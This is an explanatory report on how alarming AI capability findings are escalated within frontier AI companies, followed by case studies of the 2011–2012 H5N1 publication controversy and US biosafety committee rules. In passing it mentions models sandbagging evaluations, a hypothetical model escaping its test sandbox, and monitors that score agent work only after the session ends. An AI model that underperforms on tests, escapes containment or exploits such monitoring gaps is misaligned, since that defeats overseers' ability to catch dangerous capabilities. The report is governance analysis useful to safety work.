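# How Alarming Findings Reach Decision-Makers Inside AI Companies

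## What an escalation procedure has to do

An escalation procedure is the set of rules for getting a worrying finding from the person who sees it to people with the power to act on it. Companies that build the most capable AI models need one because they test those models before anyone else can. They are often the first to learn that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could help cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Typically, a researcher learns this from a test result, but the person who can stop the training run or cancel the release is an executive who has not seen the result and may have commercial reasons to hope it is wrong.

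These tests are capability evaluations, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds. Automated evaluations run on every model the policy covers before release, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Deep dives are slower and cost more, and in them experts try to draw the ability out by hand or outside evaluators run their own studies. To learn what a determined attacker could get, testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out.

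A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company publishes what it will test for and how it will respond. Its core commitment, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains, is to strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer names in advance. The research group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 it counted twelve companies with a published framework, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Much of what outsiders know about escalation inside AI companies comes from these documents, which describe how a company intends to behave. Its actual behavior may differ when something goes wrong.

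### Six steps, and what can go wrong at each

For a finding to do any good, somebody has to notice it, report it, assess it, decide what to do, hold or restrict the work, and tell the outsiders who need to know. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used methods from older safety-critical industries to look for weak points in this kind of process. They studied a generic AI lab pieced together from public documents, so the gaps they found are in what companies publish, and a real company may have filled some of them privately.

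The simplest reason a company misses a risk is that nobody looks in the right place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to search for risks they had not already listed. A test can also target the right ability but fail to detect it, because the testers prompted the model badly or because the model did worse than it could have (called sandbagging).

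Then the researcher has to tell someone. They may hesitate out of ordinary doubt, because the score is odd, the test is new, and a rerun would take only a day. Vague definitions make this hesitation worse. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that AI companies pass such findings through a central office to the government agencies that could respond. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper complained, unprompted, that nobody had defined dangerous capabilities precisely enough. The paper predicts that this will produce too many reports from companies afraid of liability and too few from companies unsure that the law would protect them. Carlucci and colleagues add a more mundane failure, in which the signal exists but sits in a queue or gets lost on the way.

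Assessment takes time, and someone can always argue for one more test. Assessors can also rely too heavily on the account of whoever built what they are assessing. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this happens in code review. An AI agent submits code with its own explanation, and the human reviewer reads the explanation first, then only checks whether the code does what the agent intended. Even careful reviewers are prone to this. A safety team that reads the developers' summary before the raw results runs a similar risk.

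The published record on decisions is mixed. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies 50% or more for their rules on when a model may go ahead, the best result for any part of decision-making. But they judged it unclear, overall, who has the final say or a veto, and they gave five companies 10% or less for the escalation procedures themselves.

An escalation procedure has to make sure that a decision to stop a model takes effect. The model may already be deployed internally, writing code or running experiments for the company that built it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents mention an authority to pause or restrict such work but don't name anyone who holds it. They found a named role with the power to widen a deployment, but none with the power to narrow one. Even when the right person sees the need to shut a model down, approval can take so long that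 the order comes after the damage is done.

Telling outsiders is the step a company has most reason to delay. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that companies do it twice, first when a model meets a risk threshold, along with the safeguards they propose, and again before deployment, after they have put the safeguards in place and reassessed the risk. Outsiders can change more when they hear earlier. In the H5N1 bird flu case of 2011–2012, the US government's biosecurity advisers reviewed the papers after the experiments were over.

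### Three kinds of report

Companies send different kinds of bad news by different routes. The people who run the tests report findings that a model has a dangerous capability. At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), company leaders who review the evidence and recommend a course of action, and the company's top leadership then decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts write up the risks and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide and inform the board.

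OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan for when something has already gone wrong. The company may first learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff grade the severity, a response team contains the problem and looks for its cause, and the company works out whether the law requires it to report the incident.

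A report that the company has broken its own policy needs a route around the people in charge of that policy, since they may be the ones who broke it. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, gives staff at least one executive to contact outside the RSO's chain of command, and brings in a board member when the complaint concerns the RSO. OpenAI sends such reports through its Raising Concerns Policy. Many breaches will be minor. In its policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) lists several that it found in its first year under the policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from all of them minimal, but the weak tests deserve more attention than the late ones because they can miss a dangerous capability.

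One event can call for all three kinds of report. Suppose a model escapes its sealed environment during a test that staff ran without the safeguards the policy required. This is a capability finding, an incident and a breach of policy, and the three groups responsible for these may each assume that another group is handling it.

### Triggers, default actions and the burden of proof

A trigger is the event or test result that obliges someone to report, review or stop. The UK government advised making triggers specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also advised setting lower "buffer" thresholds, so that action starts before a model reaches the more serious threshold, and allowing for worrying observations that no planned test would produce. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and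 Concordia AI that has such a buffer. A model that nears a "yellow line" gets extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release.

Few companies write triggers that outsiders could check. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve 10% or less for measurable thresholds, and companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" instead of numbers. Even a measurable trigger can come too late. One of OpenAI's triggers for self-improving AI is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone with the data could verify that, but only after months of faster progress. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign.

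The default action is what happens if nobody decides in time. It matters most when executives are unavailable or disagree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes stopping the default when a model reaches Critical, the highest level of danger. Further development must then halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In the lab that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the default is to continue. Monitoring software scores an AI agent's work only after the session has ended, so a warning can arrive when the agent's code is already part of the company's systems.

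METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. But when Stelling and colleagues scored how binding the commitments to halt were, they gave no company more than 50%. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Work continues until someone produces evidence of danger if the rule is "stop if danger is shown", but halts until someone produces evidence of safety if the rule is "stop if danger cannot be ruled out". Both rules lead to the same decision when a model is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, but tests often don't settle whether it is either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

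That middle ground has grown as models have improved. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway to avoid relying on that judgement alone. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold simply because it could not rule this out.

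Taken literally, the stricter rule would never let anything through, because no set of tests can prove that an ability is absent. Somebody has to say what chance of a missed ability is acceptable.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in both of these examples are invented. Suppose that an alarm has to pass through five hand-offs on its way from the researcher to the people who can stop the work, and that each hand-off passes on a true alarm with probability 0.9. That is a respectable rate for busy people dealing with ambiguous news. The chance that the alarm arrives is

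0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

About 59% of true alarms get through, even though no single person in the chain has done badly. Adding a second, independent route of the same kind raises the chance of arrival to about 83% (1 − (1 − 0.59)² ≈ 0.83), because an alarm then fails to arrive only if both routes fail.

The gain depends on the two routes being independent. If both end at the same executive, they share the fifth hand-off, the figure drops to about 79%, and that executive alone can stop one alarm in ten. Shortening the chain also helps, since a single route with three hand-offs delivers 73% of alarms. Practice presumably helps too. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA their highest mark for escalation, 75%, because it commits to regular safety drills.

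The other example is about when to pause. Let C be the loss from pausing, whether or not the danger is real, and let L be the loss from missing a real danger. If the probability of danger is p, going ahead has an expected loss of p × L. Pausing is better when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. With C = 1 and L = 200, pausing is better whenever the probability of danger is above 0.5%.

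On these numbers, the work should stop even if the probability of danger is only 1%, which nobody would say amounts to having "shown" a danger. This is much closer to "stop if danger cannot be ruled out", but it also specifies how low the probability must be for work to continue. The calculation assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the break-even point doubles to 1%. The harder problem is that no one knows p or L precisely. Some companies have published rough versions of parts of the calculation. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, and Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

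### What false alarms cost

At the break-even point in that example, 199 pauses out of 200 interrupt harmless work. The pauses are worth it by that calculation, but the people who live through them may come to feel otherwise, and the procedure depends on their patience. Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls could weaken under this kind of pressure: staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, exceptions to permissions pile up, and reviewers get more work but no more time. Each change is reasonable by itself, but all of them loosen control. If weariness cut the reliability of each hand-off from 0.9 to 0.8, the share of true alarms reaching the top by a single route would fall from 59% to 33%. A false alarm therefore wastes days of work and also makes people slower to believe the next alarm.

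Too many reports can overwhelm the recipients as well. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cites the trouble that the CyberTipline, a US reporting line, has had managing reports of child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses for a long time to put safety measures in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the argument depends on rivals being close behind and not stopping too. It still identifies a real drawback of stopping alone for months, but it is a weak objection to a two-day hold to repeat a test.

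An escalation procedure needs options less disruptive than a full pause. OpenAI says its SAG tries to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If a company can limit a model to a few staff, or delay one release, at a tenth of the cost of a full pause, and this protects just as well in the meantime, the break-even probability in the example falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Lower-cost holds make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence and easier for a junior researcher to request a hold.

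### Five points of comparison

Procedures in biology and AI differ in most details, but the same five points show how any of them would treat an alarming result.

1. Who must report: whether particular people have a duty to pass a finding on, or whether it depends on someone choosing to speak up.
2. What the trigger is, and whether two people looking at the same evidence would agree that a model or an experiment had met it.
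3. Who decides, and how independent they are of the people who gain if the work goes ahead.
4. What happens by default while the decision is pending, or if it never comes.
5. Whom the company or laboratory tells outside its own walls, and whether it tells them while they can still affect the outcome.

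## The H5N1 bird flu papers and the US biosecurity board, 2011–2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all of these people caught the virus from poultry. Scientists had worried for years that it might evolve to spread easily from person to person, but did not know whether it could.

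In 2011 two research teams produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US government had paid for both studies, but it did not consider whether the results were safe to publish until the teams had finished their experiments and submitted their papers, Fouchier to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*.

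### Who had already looked at the work

In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research. The panel called for experiments on how the virus might come to spread between people, and the NIH then commissioned several, including these two. Such research is "dual-use", meaning that its results could help protect people or help someone harm them. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, told *Nature* that its members thought hard about laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Scientific American republished the *Nature* article as *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

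More people checked the projects over the following years. Anthony Fauci, director of the NIH institute that funded both studies, listed these checks for the Senate in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012). Outside experts judged the proposals on scientific merit and relevance to public health, and NIH staff read a progress report every year. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which review genetic work at their own institutions, looked at the safety precautions. Inspectors visited both laboratories several times and found that they followed the recommended practices.

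All of these people may have done their jobs well, but none of them had the job of asking whether someone could misuse the results. The Congressional Research Service found that funding agencies did not check for this systematically, and that the NIH did not know the results could be dangerous until the authors submitted their papers.

The criteria for such a check already existed. In 2004 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, including making a pathogen more transmissible. The committee also called for a national advisory board, and in 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Two years later the board proposed rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious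 harm. The board wanted researchers and their institutions to watch for DURC from the start of a project. Scientists resisted the extra procedures, and by 2011 the government still had no working system.

The NSABB could act only when the administration asked it to. At the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing *Biological Security* (2012), its acting chair, Paul Keim, said, "We do whatever the Administration asks us to do", and added that it did nothing else. So although the United States had a written trigger that these experiments met, nobody had a duty to apply it.

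The journals were the last check on the research. Many editors had voluntarily screened papers for their potential use in weapons since 2003, but they saw a paper only after the work was finished. By then, news of the results was already spreading. Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta in September 2011, weeks before the NSABB received anything.

It isn't clear who raised the alarm. Fauci credits staff at his institute, who referred the papers to the NIH office that manages the NSABB. But Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that the White House's national security staff saw the papers and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department. The board also credited the researchers, the journals and their peer reviewers with spotting the problem. These accounts may all be true, but none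 describes anyone following a rule that required a report.

### The first review

On 12 October 2011 eight members of the NSABB began to receive the papers by FedEx, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The board's other voting members soon joined the review, bringing the number of voting members to 22, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. The government had asked them to assess how the research could be misused, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating it, and recommend how to communicate it responsibly. It had not asked them whether the experiments should have gone ahead. The members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls over five and a half weeks. Keim later told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that this was too little time for the work.

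The board published its reasoning in January 2012, and the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints it. The members admitted that they could not estimate the danger precisely, because it depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people and on how well prepared the public was. They put most weight on the size of the possible harm, because if H5N1 became able to spread between people and stayed as deadly as it was, it could cause a catastrophic pandemic.

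The board thought the main benefit of publishing was the warning that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. Governments now had that warning and could start preparing without knowing how the two teams had done it. The board argued that if the journals printed the conclusions but left out the methods and other details, the public would get most of the benefit at much less risk.

Some members had to be persuaded. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, at first thought redaction was a slippery slope, but he came to believe the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, repeatedly pointed out that publication is irreversible. "You can't unring a bell," he said. The members agreed unanimously that the papers should not appear in full, but according to Keim, they split on the proposal to publish redacted versions instead.

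The board reached its decision on 21 November, and HHS accepted and announced it on 20 December. The NSABB had never before recommended withholding anything. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on the flu virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Keim later wished the board had had more time to consider them, and he had some regrets about the decision "because of the impact it would have had on policy".

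The advice was not binding. HHS had no authority over the journals, and in an earlier case it had failed to persuade a journal not to publish. If the editors had ignored the recommendation, the papers would have come out in full, so the delay depended on their goodwill. Both journals waited and agreed to consider redacted versions, but only if the government found a way to get the full details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, a condition that turned out to be the plan's weak point.

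### The pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on any work with H5N1 viruses that could already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. Fauci had encouraged the pause, and the US agencies that funded such work said they would observe it too.

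The NSABB had discussed a moratorium on broadly communicating results like these until scientists and governments agreed how to handle them. The researchers paused experiments instead, which allowed time to debate future work but did nothing to contain the two sets of results already written up. The pause lasted much longer than planned. A WHO meeting in February extended it until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further research, and in April Fauci told the Senate that he supported an extension but the critical issue was "for how long". The pause ended in January 2013, about a year after it began.

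The WHO held its meeting in Geneva on 16–17 February. Twenty-two people attended, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating and some people directly involved in the research or its publication. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and heard from both authors. The group disagreed with the NSABB, though its conclusions were not binding. It preferred full publication, once there was a plan for explaining the work to the public and a review of the safety and security questions it raised. It also concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health officials urgently needed the information.

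The two groups disagreed partly because they had different questions to answer. The WHO had asked for practical ways to handle access to the findings and look after the viruses, and told participants not to debate the wider concerns. Most participants were academic flu researchers, according to Scientific American, and Tu, in *Between Publishing and Perishing*, counted one bioethicist. Such a group was unlikely to put the risk of misuse first. But it included the people who would have had to make restricted access work, and they did not believe anyone could do it in time.

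### Why restricted publication failed

HHS had promised in December to set up a secure way of sharing the details. That would have required deciding who qualified, checking them, sending them the information safely and keeping it confidential in dozens of countries. Neither the WHO nor the US government could say who would run such a system. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told a critic in Congress that the government had never needed one. The NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that the government still had not found a workable mechanism by the end of March.

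Export-control law made it harder to release the details only to those who needed them. US rules restrict the transfer of technical information about certain pathogens to foreigners, even inside the United States, but exempt "fundamental research", work that scientists ordinarily publish and share freely. The Congressional Research Service explains that research loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Trying to restrict a paper could therefore bring it under export controls, and the laboratories that most needed the details were mostly abroad. NIH director Francis Collins told the board that these rules, together with other countries' freedom-of-information laws, made it impossible to set up selective release quickly.

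In early April, Tu writes, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish and that he faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine if he published without one. It also barred him from discussing the work with foreigners. Fouchier first said that he would ignore the order, then applied for a licence and got it. This seems to have been the only hold on either paper that had the force of law.

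Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had supplied virus samples to researchers, and in 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had agreed on a framework that tied the sharing of samples to the sharing of benefits. If the United States held back what scientists had learned from those samples, the countries might stop sending them. Officials in places like Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as withholding the findings from them.

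US policy also had no category for the NSABB's proposal, which fell between open and classified. A 1985 presidential directive says that fundamental research should be one or the other. Tu doubts that the proposal would have protected anyone, because hundreds of scientists would have qualified for access, and a scientist who wanted to cause harm might well have been among them. The FBI traced the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher in a government laboratory.

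Some people at the WHO meeting thought redaction was pointless because the methods were not new and a competent scientist could work out what was missing. But if experts could easily fill in the gaps, those with good reasons to want the details would have lost little by the redaction. The argument gives more reason to expect little from secrecy than to reject trying it for a few months.

### The reversal of 29–30 March

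At the end of February, HHS asked the NSABB to reconsider the papers in revised form. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported the announcement from a conference in Washington, where Fouchier presented data suggesting that his virus was less dangerous than people had been led to believe. Many had wrongly thought that ferrets died when they caught it through the air.

The board met on the NIH campus. Members read the new versions in silence for two hours, heard from both authors and questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. Intelligence officials also gave them a classified briefing. Keim could not give details, but he told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the briefing gave many members the impression that publishing in full would not add much to the risk of misuse, and that not publishing would probably do diplomatic damage.

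Eighteen members voted unanimously that *Nature* should publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, because they judged his virus to be less dangerous. They voted 12–6 that *Science* should publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further clarification.

The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm, that knowing the specific genetic changes could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, and that secrecy would hurt international cooperation against the next pandemic. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to do harm. They expected little benefit soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread, and they worried that officials might concentrate on the changes made in the laboratory and miss different ones that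 arose in nature.

HHS accepted the recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

It is hard to say how much of the reversal came from new evidence. The official explanation was mainly the clarified data, new information about the virus in the wild, and the security briefing. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said that nothing he heard made the virus look less transmissible or less deadly to him. The options had also changed. In November the board could recommend a middle course, but by the end of March members understood that they had to choose between full publication and none. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. The Congressional Research Service points out that the board never said how much weight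 it gave to each factor, so nobody can tell whether the vote would have gone the same way if a sharing system had existed.

### The case for publishing and the case against

Fauci argued for openness before the Senate. Flu viruses mutate constantly, and in his view nature was "the most dangerous bioterrorist". To stay ahead of it, researchers had to know which mutations mattered and share their findings with those tracking outbreaks. He accepted that the data might have little immediate use, but said that knowledge builds in small steps and that the NIH would fund very little if it paid only for quick results. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which also supported publishing in full.

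Thomas Inglesby, who ran the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. He doubted the benefit, because few countries collected enough data to spot the genetic changes in time, and they would cull an infected flock whatever the changes were. He also worried about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work. Such accidents are uncommon, but The Intercept (2022) reported two at a University of Wisconsin laboratory in 2013 that involved modified H5N1 strains.

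Inglesby's strongest point was that a virus spreading as widely as seasonal flu would kill around six million people even with only a hundredth of the death rate seen in confirmed H5N1 cases. Seasonal flu can infect a billion people in a year, and a hundredth of the H5N1 rate is about 0.6%.

The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Both supported the pause, and Inglesby agreed that basic research does not usually need quick results to be justified. He argued that this research was a rare exception, and that its defenders had been promising urgent benefits without showing them. The urgency mattered because the WHO group gave it as its reason for rejecting redaction. If health officials had no pressing use for the details, the journals could have waited a year while governments tried to set up a way to share them safely. On this point the sceptics seem to have had the stronger argument,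 since even Fauci defended the research mainly by its long-term value. The diplomatic harm of waiting is harder to dismiss, but the evidence for it came largely from a briefing that outsiders could not examine.

### Osterholm's letter

On 12 April Osterholm wrote a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and copied the other members. The letter soon leaked. He had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's, and he believed NIH officials had arranged the March meeting in a way that was bound to produce a reversal. He thought they had wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, though he did not accuse them of a sinister motive.

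CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out Osterholm's complaints, which were fairly specific. (Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) He said the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision affected them too. He also said nobody who fought bird flu on the front line came to say whether the data would help. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it left out the danger of irresponsible researchers repeating the work without proper precautions. And he said that at the meeting Fouchier had described further unpublished work that would raise all the same questions.

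Patterson rejected the charge in a letter, which CIDRAP News summarised in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had not commented on it. She also said that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had spoken for disease surveillance and control, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough. The board's members, she added, were experts chosen for their ability to give impartial advice. Osterholm had written that he tried to get other senior flu experts invited, but Patterson wrote that the NIH had received no such suggestions from him.

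Keim, who chaired the meeting and kept his own vote secret, gave the most useful account. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the witness list was biased, since the main speakers were the authors, who wanted to publish, and a scientist who worked with them. He did not think this had swayed the board, because scientists are used to challenging each other's claims. But he conceded that members could not do the same with the intelligence briefing and had to take it largely on faith, and he believed it had a great effect on the result. Osterholm was right that nobody had seriously tested one of the most influential pieces of evidence, though he may have been wrong about the agency's intentions.

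The NIH had paid for the research, and it also managed the board that was judging whether to publish it. Many of the board's scientists depended on NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the possibility of offending the NIH had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea that his institute might punish members for their votes "preposterous". He was probably sincere, but board members could not be certain of that when they voted. Ehrlich later proposed replacing the NSABB with a commission that would have its own staff and budget, could call its own meetings, and would limit a funding agency's role in reviewing its own projects.

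### What an earlier reviewer could have known

Almost everyone involved came to agree that the concerns had been raised too late. Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". That criticism is easy to make in hindsight, and whether it is fair depends on what someone could have seen at the time.

A reviewer who read the proposals would have known the purpose of the work. The NIH panel had asked for research on how bird flu might come to spread between people, and making a pathogen more transmissible was on the Fink committee's list. Keim thought that the panel should have seen the problem. Luiggi's *H5N1 Insiders Speak Out* reports that Lynn Enquist, a Princeton biologist on the NSABB, said the experiments clearly belonged on the list, and Ehrlich wrote that this was clear "from early on". All three were speaking with hindsight, but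 the work fit the list regardless of how the experiments turned out. In 2001, by contrast, researchers working on pest control accidentally made a mouse virus deadlier, a result that no reviewer of their proposal could have expected.

The same reviewer could not have known whether the H5N1 experiments would succeed, since finding that out was the point of doing them. No one could have known how deadly the new viruses would be, or how easily other people could repeat the work. Even with the finished papers, 18 well-informed people could not agree on these questions, and Keim attributed some of the uncertainty to the small number of ferrets in the experiments. If the NSABB had met in 2007 to decide whether the eventual papers should be published, it would have been guessing.

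An early review could instead have asked whether a safer version of the experiment would answer the same question, and told the researchers to report back before they presented or submitted anything surprising. It could also have raised the problem of sharing sensitive results years before anyone needed a solution. Reviewers could have done this without predicting the results, and it need not have delayed much other research. When the NIH reviewed its portfolio in 2012, under a policy the government issued during the March meeting, it classed only 10 of 381 outside projects on the most dangerous pathogens as dual use research of concern (DURC).

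An earlier date alone would not have been enough, however. The 2006 panel met two years after the Fink report, and its members knew the science as well as anybody. They thought about dangerous viruses escaping from laboratories because that was a familiar part of their work. Misuse of the results was unfamiliar, and nobody had told them to consider it.

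## Institutional biosafety committees and the US rules after H5N1

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) reviewed the bird flu projects long before the papers reached a journal, but only to check that the viruses would stay in the laboratory. Nobody had asked them to consider whether someone could misuse the results. Over the next fourteen years, the US government issued a series of policies meant to add that check, and it has replaced all but the latest. Biologists have therefore worked under written escalation procedures for much longer than AI companies have, and some of the failures are on the public record.

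### What a committee approves

The rules for IBCs are in the NIH Guidelines, which the agency first wrote nearly 50 years ago. The current edition (NIH, 2024) covers research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are genetic material that scientists have recombined or built in the laboratory. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines as a condition of the grant. NIH encourages everyone else to follow them.

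An IBC needs at least five members, who together must understand the technology and be able to judge its risks to public health and the environment. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. NIH suggests local health officials, among others. Members may not help review a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. An institution that runs laboratories at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest, must also appoint a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee and inspects the laboratories.

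For most experiments that carry some risk, the lead scientist, or principal investigator, proposes a level of containment and registers the work with the committee. The committee independently assesses the containment, the facilities and the staff's training, and the scientist cannot start until it approves. A few kinds of experiment also need approval from NIH. Scientists can begin some low-risk work as soon as they register it, and some work is exempt altogether.

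A scientist may not change an approved experiment until the committee agrees to the change. If the guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, the committee may not authorise it until NIH has decided how to contain it. In the generic AI lab that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, by contrast, work went ahead unless somebody intervened.

Scientists, committees and institutions must all report significant problems, violations, and research-related accidents or illnesses to NIH within 30 days, although a committee or institution need not repeat a report that someone else has already filed. According to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), a laboratory at biosafety level 2 must report an accident immediately if it has clearly exposed a worker. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 must report immediately even if the exposure is only possible.

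These rules leave two large gaps. The review concerns containment, so a committee can approve a project without considering what a hostile reader might do with the published paper. And because the use of a genetic technique triggers the review, NIH does not require an IBC to review work with an unmodified pathogen, however deadly.

### The Wisconsin accidents

Flu researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013. That November, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had two accidents with modified H5N1 strains, a week apart. Neither strain was known to spread between mammals, and the risk of infection was low in both accidents. The Intercept later obtained correspondence about the accidents, which shows in unusual detail how news of them passed from the laboratory to a federal agency.

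In the first accident, a researcher spilled a small amount of virus, and some splashed his protective suit. He phoned the scientist on call. Biosafety staff consulted a doctor, got him a prescription for an antiviral drug and let him go with instructions to watch his temperature. In the second, on a Saturday evening, a researcher pricked his finger with a needle. He called the laboratory manager on duty, who alerted health care providers and colleagues and drove him home, where he was quarantined for a week. Someone else arranged for his family to move to a hotel. The university told city and state health officials. A biosafety officer soon reported the accident to NIH and called the response "exceptional."

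Officials at NIH's Office of Science Policy disagreed. When they asked about quarantine, they learned that the university planned to send every exposed researcher home, whatever the risk. The NIH Guidelines allow this for low-risk exposures like these two, but require anyone who may have inhaled the virus to quarantine in a dedicated facility such as a hospital. Earlier that year Kawaoka had told NIH that he had a designated quarantine apartment for high-risk cases. The university later attributed the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between him and its administrators.

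The university chose its plan because outside health experts worried about infecting hospital staff and tying up an isolation bed, according to Rebecca Moritz, who worked in its biosafety office at the time. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who sits on the IBC at Rutgers University, was unconvinced. He pointed out that most major hospitals have rooms built for isolating infectious patients and that no homes do.

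In December NIH ordered the university to find a dedicated quarantine facility and to make sure that nobody in its high-containment laboratories worked with exposed skin, as the first researcher had at the ankles. It threatened to suspend or end Kawaoka's grant. The university disputed the skin requirement, pointing out that federal inspectors had recently visited and had not mentioned any such rule. NIH checked with the inspectors' programme, whose staff agreed with NIH. After six weeks of calls and letters, the university rewrote its policies, and on Christmas Eve NIH told it that the laboratory could resume work.

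Home quarantine was acceptable for both accidents, but NIH had found a weakness that would have mattered in a worse one. Under the guidelines, an IBC is responsible for adopting emergency plans for contaminated staff, and NIH already had Kawaoka's description of the apartment on file. But apparently nobody noticed that it contradicted the university's plan until a researcher hurt his finger, which is a good argument for requiring people to report minor accidents.

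Staff may not want to report incidents, however. The university told them in a new training slide that they "cannot have more accidents" but must report even the most minor incidents. Two minor accidents had just put the laboratory's grant at risk, so staff could reasonably wonder which instruction mattered more.

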